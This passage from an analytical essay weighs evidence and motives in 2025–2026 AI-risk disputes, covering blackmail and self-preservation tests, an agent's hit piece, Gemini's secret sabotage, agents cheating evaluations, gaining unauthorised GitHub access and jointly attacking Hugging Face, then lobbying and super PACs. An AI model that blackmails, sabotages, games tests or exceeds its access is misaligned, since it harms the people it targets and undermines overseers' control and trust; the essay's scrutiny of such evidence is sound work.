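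*Lessons from a Chimp*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, makes a more careful objection. It distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. It argues that the blackmail result is weak evidence of what the model tends to do, because nobody knows whether it would have done the same in "a less contrived scenario". The paper adds that the Anthropic team "admit" in supplementary material how far the scenario encouraged blackmail, which is a little unfair, since Anthropic also says so in its main post.

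They also proposed that researchers report how often a behaviour occurs and under what conditions, and check whether the menacing story affects it. For example, a tester could tell a model to recommend one dessert and then say that another is better. If the model wavers between desserts as often as other models waver between finishing a task and shutting down, contradictory instructions explain both results, and there is no need to suppose that a model wants to survive.

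These requests were reasonable, and a laboratory could meet most of them quickly. The demand for a less contrived scenario is harder to meet because any invented company could always be made more realistic. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a defence of such tests, suggests measuring how strongly a prompt pushes a model to act on its own. Researchers could then compare invented prompts with those that businesses write, and critics could specify how much realism they want.

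Small changes in a prompt's wording matter. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi reported an outsider's test that tied the self-preservation result to one line of the prompt, about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. The test gives good reason to doubt that the models have a general drive to survive. It is less reassuring about safety, because a customer could write a similar line without thinking about it.

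Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before it acted. Across 500 runs, the model blackmailed in 55.1% of the cases where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. Staged tests may therefore understate the problem. But only about 19% of all the runs in which the model gave an answer ended in blackmail, so raising the question seems to have prevented most of the misconduct.

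Sacks's point about real use was fair but open to question when he made it. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a widely used software library, after he rejected its code. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, describes this as an attempt to shame him into accepting the changes. The agent's anonymous operator said that he had neither ordered the article nor read it beforehand, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He had given the agent a personality file with instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down".

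This only partly matches Sacks's request. The agent pressured a person, apparently without being asked, but it published its accusations and did not threaten to reveal a secret. Nobody can check the operator's story, although Shambaugh believes it.

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) systematically searched for such cases in more than 183,000 transcripts that people had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. They identified 698 incidents of "scheming-related" behaviour, such as an agent lying to its user or evading a safeguard, but none was catastrophic. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while the number of posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold.

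The count cannot show how common the behaviour is, because people choose surprising conversations to post. Some of the growth may come from wider use of agents, and users can fake screenshots. But the cases make it hard to argue that the behaviour occurs only in laboratories.

In May 2026 Anthropic staff gave an explanation that partly supports the critics. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of chat, without the tools that agents use. They think the model treated the prompt in the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction. Training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The critics were probably right that the model was playing a part, but an agent doing so with access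 to a company's email can still do damage.

Other training cut the rate to almost zero, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that such scores can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored nearly zero after training on scenarios like those in the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A developer's report of a 0% rate therefore needs as much checking as its report of a 96% rate.

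In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures in newer models. In one simulation, an AI agent objected to an experiment that its team had decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, while ten other models never did so in 200 runs combined. With only 20 runs, the estimate of Gemini's sabotage rate is imprecise (roughly 34% to 74%), and the researchers had adjusted the scenario while testing it on a few models, including Gemini. Gemini also remarked in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test.

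Lynch and colleagues disclose these limits and have published all 240 transcripts, which meets much of the request by AISI staff for rates and conditions. One of the five researchers works at AISI. They haven't shown how often agents sabotage ordinary work, which no staged test could show.

### Espionage that outsiders could not check

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. It estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions.

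Security researchers complained that Anthropic had given them nothing to check. Firms that expose a hacking group usually publish "indicators of compromise", technical traces such as network addresses that let others search their own systems for the same intruder, but Anthropic published none. It also did not explain how it had calculated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The figure could be a share of the commands, the hours or the skilled work. The choice of measure matters because someone who makes the five decisions an operation depends on may contribute more than software that runs thousands of routine commands.

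Both requests were reasonable. Demands for the victims' names or the attackers' exact prompts were less reasonable, since publishing these details could harm the victims or help imitators. Anthropic said it had informed the authorities and the affected organisations. It could also have shown its records in confidence to another security firm or a government agency willing to vouch for them publicly.

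Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. The error shows why outsiders need to review a company's account of its own investigation, but it does not suggest that Anthropic invented the campaign. Anthropic's report also included facts that reflect poorly on its product, such as Claude claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

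The attack on Hugging Face eight months later made it easier to believe that AI agents can carry out long operations with little help, but it is not evidence about what GTG-1002 did. The public case still depends largely on Anthropic's word. Anthropic was well placed to see how people were using Claude, so its claim of serious misuse is credible. The percentage deserves much less confidence until somebody explains what it measures.

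### Mythos Preview and the charge of marketing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not release it to the public, because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected organisations would get access first so they could repair their systems. According to Anthropic, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

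Many people called this marketing, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. The suspicion was natural, since a company that calls its product too dangerous to release is also advertising how powerful it is. Sceptics with technical knowledge more usefully asked how many of the reported flaws were false alarms, how much human experts had helped, and whether cheaper models could find the same flaws.

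Anthropic could answer only in part because, it said, more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and publishing them would have helped criminals. Human reviewers had examined 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. The claim of thousands of flaws therefore depended on extrapolating from a sample.

For some flaws that it kept secret, Anthropic published a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the text of its report. Anyone who later reads the full report can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had already written that text in April. This lets critics check a claim later without making the flaw public now, but only if Anthropic publishes the report.

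The security firm AISLE tested cheaper models by giving several small ones the passages of code that contained some of the published flaws, and many of the models recognised the problem. This only somewhat weakens the claim that Mythos was unique, because AISLE had already picked out the right passages, and finding them in a huge program is much of the work.

AISI published its own tests of Mythos less than a week after the announcement. The model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 60%. The institute noted that the simulated network had no defenders and that the model faced no penalty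 for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target.

Those tests made it unreasonable to claim that Anthropic had invented the model's ability for publicity. But they did not confirm the thousands of flaws or settle whether Anthropic had needed to withhold the model. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was available to the public, did about as well on the institute's tests. Test scores alone cannot show whether Anthropic had been too cautious or OpenAI not cautious enough.

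### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Because the victim announced the attack first, few people could plausibly call it a publicity stunt.

The argument was mostly about what the attack meant. To judge that, outsiders needed to know the agents' task, how many had taken part and whether anyone had told them to attack. OpenAI held the records, so these were reasonable questions. In August it published a technical report, and METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI agents, published a separate investigation.

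METR reported that about 1,200 agents in a test of hacking skill, which should have had no contact with one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they had mainly wanted to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Any judgment about an agent's motives is uncertain, because the reasoning a model writes down may not be what drove its behaviour.

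Some people described the summer's incidents as industrial accidents caused by simple human mistakes. The blogger thezvi quotes a viewer of a Senate hearing on rogue AI who thought every senator present rejected this description. The viewer was delighted by the hearing, and thezvi supports people who warn about AI risk, so the report of unanimity may be overstated.

Human mistakes did play a part, since people at OpenAI designed the test and the containment that failed. But a similar incident at AISI shows that an operator and an agent can both be at fault. On 4 August the institute disclosed that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had gained unauthorised access to the code-sharing site GitHub during its tests, according to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the agents internet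 access and turned off the developers' safety filters, and it had also made mistakes in some prompts. But Scientific American reports that in some runs the agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended.

The institute had no system for monitoring the test as it ran, which was also a human failing. The security expert Bruce Schneier praised the lessons the institute drew from the episode.

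Agents often take unauthorised shortcuts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that the behaviour has roots in an older problem in machine learning. An agent with a broad goal and access to real systems can do harm in this way without any agenda of its own.

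It is still unclear whether agents doing ordinary office work would have behaved like those at OpenAI, whose task was hacking. It is also impossible to tell from METR's investigation how much difference better containment would have made. A lawsuit against OpenAI and a subpoena from California's attorney general, both reported by thezvi, may reveal more of the company's records.

### Five common replies

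The same few replies recur in these disputes, and each of them is sometimes correct:

- "There is no evidence." When Sacks said that nobody had seen blackmail in real use, he could not point to a thorough search. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that no organisation monitors such incidents across all AI models.
- "It is hypothetical." This was true of the blackmail tests, as Anthropic said at the time, and it is still true of human extinction. It stopped being true of agents attacking a real company in July 2026.
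- "The test was staged." Every test is staged, so the useful question is whether the staging caused the result. Control runs can help to answer it.
- "Show us the data." Critics of the GTG-1002 report had a strong case for this. Some data would help attackers, but a developer can show it to a trusted outsider or publish a fingerprint of it.
- "It was human error." Somebody has usually made a mistake, but that does not clear the model. If an ordinary mistake by its operators is enough for an agent to attack a company, other operators will make similar mistakes.

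### Fair requests and moving standards

A critic who asks for better evidence may be trying to find out the truth, or may intend never to be satisfied. Outsiders can't see the critic's intentions, but they can check whether the critic said beforehand what evidence would be enough and whether, when someone supplied it, the critic accepted the point or asked for something else.

*Lessons from a Chimp* does well on the first question, because the AISI researchers described in July 2025 what better evidence would look like, before anyone had produced it. They also said that they took the risk seriously. The security researchers who asked Anthropic for indicators of compromise also made a specific request. Anthropic did not meet it, so nobody can accuse them of changing the request after it was met.

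Sacks's position is harder to judge because he said there were no examples in the wild without saying what would count as one. If someone showed him the Rathbun article, he could reasonably answer that the operator's personality file had caused it, or that it was not blackmail, but he would then need to say what example he would accept. He might accept a verified case in which an agent threatens somebody during ordinary work, with no instruction to be aggressive. If he agreed to that in advance and such a case appeared, he would be changing his standard by raising a new objection.

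Critics can change the proof they ask for in good faith, because the claim may have changed too. After AISI tested Mythos, sceptics could fairly ask how it would perform against a defended network, because skill in a simulation and danger in the real world are separate claims. They would have been moving the standard if they had asked for an independent test of the model's skill, received one, and still called the skill a marketing invention. Anyone who called the danger from rogue agents hypothetical before the July 2026 attack, and then blamed the attack on human error, should at least admit that the first objection no longer holds.

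New knowledge can also justify asking for new evidence. Once researchers learned that some models behave differently when they detect a test, it became reasonable to ask whether a model had detected one. But a critic who asks this only about results he dislikes is using the question as an excuse to dismiss them.

People who treat every incident as proof of coming catastrophe should also say in advance what would make them less worried, and become less worried when it happens. Suppose a campaigner cites the 96% blackmail rate as proof of danger, then dismisses a later model's score of zero by saying that the model has learned to hide the behavior. That could be true, and Kutasov and colleagues give a good reason to distrust a zero that comes from training on similar scenarios. But if no score could make the campaigner less worried, the 96% rate was not the reason for the worry. The campaigner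 should therefore name a result that would count, such as low rates in scenarios unlike any in the training.

One remedy is to set a scale of severity before incidents occur. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) came out in February, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. The institute's scale reserves its top level, 5, for a fundamental failure of control in which corrective measures do not work and the harm is on a large scale. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* puts the summer's incidents at Level 2. That title implies a good deal of foresight, which readers can test against the February report. But the grade is a useful check on claims that July 2026 proves control has already been lost, and the scale commits the institute to saying when an incident is worse.

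## Attacks on the motives of people who warn

Critics can attack the person who reports a finding without disputing the finding itself. In disputes about AI, they usually charge that a warning serves the interests of whoever gives it. A company that calls its model dangerous also advertises the model's power, and a campaigner who predicts catastrophe attracts donations, so the public can dismiss both warnings. Altman made this kind of argument when he described Anthropic's account of Mythos as marketing.

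### How a warning could pay

Economists have suspected for decades that companies ask for regulation because it protects them. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express links the same suspicion about AI companies to George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, gives the much older example of London weavers who obtained a clause in Magna Carta setting a standard for all cloth woven in the realm. In a passage that Cafe Hayek (2025) quotes, Yandle wrote that industry and labour want regulators to protect them "from competition, from technological change, and from losses".

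Yandle's title comes from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. According to the Cato Institute, churchgoers supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they shut their legal competitors for a day. Yandle concluded that a regulation lasts when two such groups want it. People who apply his theory to AI usually cast safety campaigners as the Baptists and Anthropic as the bootlegger. But the Baptists were sincere, and the bootleggers' profits did not affect whether alcohol was harmful.

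Regulatory capture can work through fixed compliance costs. Suppose a law costs every AI developer $20 million a year in audits and paperwork. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 20%. The large company might welcome the law because it hurts smaller rivals more.

How much AI rules would cost start-ups depends on whom the law covers. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed binding rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Most start-ups would pay nothing. The FRONTIER Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House that summer, also reserves full licensing for very large developers,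 according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. The bill's opponents reply that a regulator could lower the thresholds later.

Thresholds are a weaker answer when a rule limits the speed of development. If no developer may improve its models faster than a certain rate, the leading companies keep their lead. A fixed ceiling on capability would let followers catch up, because the leaders would have to stop. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree limits on the rate of progress, with an exemption from antitrust law. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* calls this a scheme to benefit Anthropic at the expense of newcomers. The word "cartel" is partly justified, since competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing not to outdo each other, whatever their reasons.

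The other half of the charge is about donors. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, gets its money mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the safety movement, adds that Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. The American Conservative points out that Open Philanthropy has partly funded METR, the group that investigated the Hugging Face attack. It also notes that Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, has since joined Anthropic, where his wife Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, is president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

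These ties are worth asking about, especially now that Amodei wants outside evaluators inside every frontier developer. But some critics claim much more than the ties show. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) describes the institutions that such regulation would rely on as "directly controlled" by Anthropic and people around it, but a grant and a marriage do not establish control. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) objects to METR partly because its chief executive has advocated open borders, which is irrelevant to whether METR reads computer logs correctly.

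### Sacks against Anthropic

David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", brought the charge into government. On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted in Quartz, *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*). The next day Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Two weeks earlier, Governor Newsom had signed California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported.

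Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei also rejected the attack and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company.

Sacks made one claim about Anthropic's purpose and another about the effect of state laws. Anyone can check the second by reading the laws, but outsiders cannot inspect a company's purpose in the same way. SB 53 puts its main duties on large developers, so it is a poor example of a law that burdens start-ups, although a small company could struggle to follow fifty different state laws even if each one is mild. Even if Sacks was right about Anthropic's purpose, Clark's description of AI could still be accurate.

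That same week, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, also questioned the motives of safety groups. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that Sacks and Kwon separately alleged that some advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes, and that safety groups saw this as an attempt to intimidate them. Kwon's allegation fits poorly with the theory that the big developers spread alarm for profit, since an executive at one of the biggest was trying to discredit people who raised it.

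### September 2026

Eleven months later the argument about motives reached the president. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everybody before the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He also wrote that executives who choose sober words for the press express fear in private.

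Fortune (2026) noted that more senior people had made much the same argument at least four times since 2023. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million views. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days.

One of his former colleagues, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly confirmed what he had said about their beliefs. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He also said that current models pose no such threat, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping an AI far smarter than people aligned with their intentions. The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* gives what appears to be his figure, but attributes it to an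 engineer who had resigned and shortens the period to the end of this decade.

Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*. On 12 September he published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that AI was starting to help build its own successors, and that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face might take over "the entire internet" within six to twelve months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

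- Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreement with others, including China's.

Amodei did not ask for a halt. Altman and Elon Musk supported him, and Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI as well. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that Anthropic had already confidentially sent US regulators draft documents for a share sale. Investors would soon be valuing a company whose chief executive was calling its technology dangerous.

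Trump responded on 14 September, writing that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX" and claiming there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, ABC News reported. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Later that day he repeated the word "hoax" by telephone to the All-In Summit, a technology conference, but added that "we have to be a little bit careful", according to CBN's *Whole Thing Is a Hoax*. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, traces the president's theme to his allies in Silicon Valley. Sacks had spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his co-hosts on the All-In podcast had suggested that the alarm was a "psyop" tied to the elections and to competition from open models.

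Some Republican senators suggested that the companies had commercial motives for their warnings. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told Raw Story (*I'm not buying it*, 2026) that he saw "rent-seeking by giant companies", meaning an attempt to use the government to gain profits they could not earn in the market. Rick Scott of Florida said that when he was governor, businesses that asked for regulation were really saying "I don't want any competition". Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they would sell later. Other Republicans took the warnings more seriously, including Josh Hawley of Missouri, who presented the Hugging Face attack to a Senate hearing on rogue AI.

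Cruz and Trump cannot both be right, because rules that bankrupted the companies would not lock in their dominance. Stigler's theory supports Cruz's version. Trump's question, taken literally, is a reason to believe the warnings, since executives would be unlikely to ask for ruinous rules unless they feared something worse.

Scott also asked why anybody would build something they expected to kill their own family. Coxon had addressed this in his thread. He thought many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but believed they had to build the technology first because nobody else would act responsibly. That reason is coherent but also convenient, because it lets a person believe in the danger and keep the job.

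### Who was behind the backlash

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), published in the newsletter Model Republic, Tyler Johnston tried to find out who was driving the attacks on people who warn about AI. Johnston founded the Midas Project, a group critical of AI companies. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts, and he sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Some called the safety movement a "doomer cult" or tied it to the "woke left", while others criticised METR or argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. Posts in all nine categories jumped immediately after Coxon resigned.

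According to Johnston, much of this came from accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups working for it. They included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the All-In podcast and Leading the Future, a super PAC that started with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz and others. He conceded that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI, but concluded that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

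Johnston's method cannot show that anybody coordinated the backlash. Coxon's thread had more than 170 million views, so a burst of hostile posts was likely even without a plan. Shared scripts, instructions or payments for particular posts would be better evidence of coordination. The searches looked for posts that made the nine arguments, so they cannot show what share of all sceptics have ties to industry. He also found heavy posting by critics with no known ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and by a few on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who regard safety fears as industry hype. AI tools will also have misclassified some posts, and a reader would need to know how many.

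Running the same searches on posts that supported Coxon would give a useful comparison. It would probably turn up many accounts with ties to safety organisations, and few campaigners would accept this as proof that concern about AI is a psyop. Johnston's point is narrower: some of the accounts that accused others of running a bought campaign did belong to organisations with a stake in avoiding regulation. This is much easier to verify, because the posts are public and a super PAC has to disclose its donors.

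### How much a motive matters

A person's motive for making a claim doesn't make it false, and people who can examine the evidence don't need to trust whoever presents it. Hugging Face announced the July attack itself, so METR's donors are irrelevant to whether it happened. The donors are slightly more relevant to METR's opinion about the agents' goals, because METR formed that opinion from records that most people will never see.

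Motive matters when listeners have to take a speaker's word, because a warning is evidence only to the extent that the speaker is more likely to give it when the danger is real. Suppose a listener thinks a danger is 10% likely, and believes that a company would announce it 90% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' theorem, the announcement triples the odds and raises the probability to 25%. If the company profits from alarm and would make the announcement 90% of the time either way, the probability stays at 10%. A motive can therefore cancel a warning's value as evidence, but it cannot push the probability below what it was before the warning. Proving that every AI company had a selfish reason to sound the alarm would not show that the danger was a hoax.

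By the same reasoning, a warning counts for more when the speaker gives something up to make it. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees must stay six months before any stock vests, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* reports that he still owns stock in OpenAI, but he was if anything harsher about OpenAI than about Anthropic. Giving up the money is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, although fame can be a reward too. It is much weaker evidence that he was right, since sincere people make mistakes.

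Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. His statement that neither company "is acting responsibly" therefore rests mainly on his view of the race between them, which outsiders can judge for themselves. He could report firsthand what his colleagues believed, and Hubinger backed him up. But colleagues who read the same papers may share the same error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people.

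The Dossier finds it suspicious that Coxon had worked at Anthropic so briefly and that Amodei agreed with him instead of condemning him. But if Amodei had condemned him, other critics would have taken that as a sign that Anthropic punishes dissent. Since either response would have looked suspicious, Amodei's agreement is not useful as evidence.

### Does the record look like marketing?

thezvi disputes the claim that AI companies spread alarm to sell their products or obtain favourable rules. If they did, he argues, they would encourage their staff to join in, and the most worried employees would not need to resign before speaking, but the companies do the reverse. Most of the people who spoke about extinction in a set of Palisade Research interviews had already left the companies. He attributes this to current employees facing cultural pressure to keep quiet and sometimes lacking permission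 to speak, especially at Anthropic.

This is weak evidence against the marketing theory. Large companies control what employees tell the press, whether the message is frightening or soothing. Hubinger was still at Anthropic when he wrote his post, so that control cannot be complete. The most prominent warning in September came from the chief executive, which fits the marketing theory.

Companies seeking regulatory capture would also be expected to support strict rules. Anthropic did in June, when it called for mandatory outside testing and a government agency that could block dangerous models. In October, however, Politico reported that the company was showing lawmakers a draft bill that set a high bar for government intervention. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could have a model blocked only if it posed a foreseeable,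 imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The bill would override some state laws, including California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

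The sharpest criticism came from people who share Anthropic's stated fears. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi wrote that the company's policy team seemed to have put business ahead of safety. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the bill left out harms such as fraud and could stop states from passing stronger laws.

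Bullock suggested a less selfish reason for the weak shutdown power: a president who dislikes a particular AI company could abuse a stronger power. Anthropic had grounds for that fear, because Washington had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that the company would revise the language on state laws. thezvi quotes and rejects this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

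At the end of November Amodei published a second essay with stricter demands. He now wanted a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and he wanted the government to be able to block a model's training inside a company as well as its release. He also opposed any broad override of state laws, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei added that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If that is the real reason, Anthropic accepted a delay it would have avoided if its warnings were only marketing. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company would have needed the time anyway, but an embedded evaluator could.

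The share sale does not show whether alarm attracts investors either. In September The New Indian Express wrote that people expected the sale to value Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, and by 1 December Hot Air put the valuation at about $1.5 trillion. The lower figure does not suggest that alarm helped, but many other things affect a share price, and nobody knows what the valuation would have been if Amodei had kept quiet.

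OpenAI fits the theory worse than Anthropic does. Altman endorsed pacing in September, while his colleague Greg Brockman was among the main funders of Leading the Future, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). If OpenAI had a single plan to profit from fear, we would not expect one leader to call for restraint while another paid to elect politicians who oppose regulation.

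The record looks more like that of a company with mixed motives than a marketing campaign. Amodei appears to believe in the danger, and Anthropic also appears to want rules it can accept. Critics can fit almost any of these facts to the charge of self-interest, because they can call strict rules regulatory capture and weak rules protection of the business. Anyone who makes the charge should therefore say what a disinterested company would have done. Such a company might have supported rules that cost it more than they cost its rivals, and let outsiders verify that it kept its promises.

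### The interests of the accusers

Most of the prominent accusers have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Brad Gerstner, who told CBN that "hyperbolic scare tactics" hid a political agenda, runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital. Jensen Huang, who has called the risks of AI overblown, heads Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers and would probably sell fewer in a slowdown. Basu thinks Trump has come to see the AI boom as his own achievement and the safety revolt as an attempt to deny him his place in history.

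Likewise, reassurance from someone who would offer it whether or not the danger was real should not change a listener's estimate of the danger. But that person's arguments deserve the same hearing as anyone else's. Sacks was right that Anthropic had adjusted the prompts in its blackmail tests to get more misconduct, and readers could confirm this in Anthropic's own account regardless of his investments. Dismissing him because he is an investor would repeat the mistake he made with Clark.

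Critics who agree that the companies are self-interested draw opposite conclusions. Cruz and Scott distrust the companies' requests for regulation and would rather not grant them. The Tribune suspects that Amodei's plan is meant to prevent government regulation, and wants governments to take charge instead. On its own, distrust supports The Tribune's conclusion, because a company that would mislead the public about danger for money is unlikely to police itself well. Cruz's side can answer that companies may also capture a regulator, and would then control any new powers it had been given.

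That answer is strongest on who inspects. Under Anthropic's draft bill, developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A firm with a contract that size has a reason to want it renewed, even if no payment depends on a favourable report. Lawmakers could reduce this conflict of interest by having a public body choose the evaluators and bill the companies for their work.

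## Money, front groups and paid messengers

Some of the accounts that attacked AI warnings in September 2026 had ties to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes most new AI regulation. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it must disclose its donors and may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's organisers have therefore also set up a non-profit, which can keep its donors secret, and a separate committee for each party, which can tailor its message to that party's voters.

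### Leading the Future

Leading the Future announced in August 2025 that it had $100 million to support politicians friendly to AI and oppose those who stood in its way. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) lists its main backers as Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm where Casado is a partner, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir, and the investor Ron Conway also supported it. The group said it would fight policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States, and it wants a single national rulebook in place of state laws.

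The super PAC Leading the Future is run by two consultants, Josh Vlasto, who has worked for leading Democrats, and Zac Moffatt, who was a digital director for the Republican presidential candidate Mitt Romney. It copied the method of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, for which Vlasto is also a spokesman. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown, a crypto sceptic, and he lost his seat. In *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, Piper (2026) thinks that victories like this one probably made many candidates reluctant to propose rules for crypto.

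Leading the Future passes most of its money on to other committees. Koltai's (2026) Bellingcat investigation, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, used the group's reports to the Federal Election Commission. The group had paid out about $52 million, including $20 million to Think Big, which addresses Democratic voters, and $20 million to American Mission, which addresses Republicans. When Think Big spends that money on an advertisement, the same dollars appear in both groups' accounts. Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028* (2026) warns that adding the transfers to the advertising spending counts them twice.

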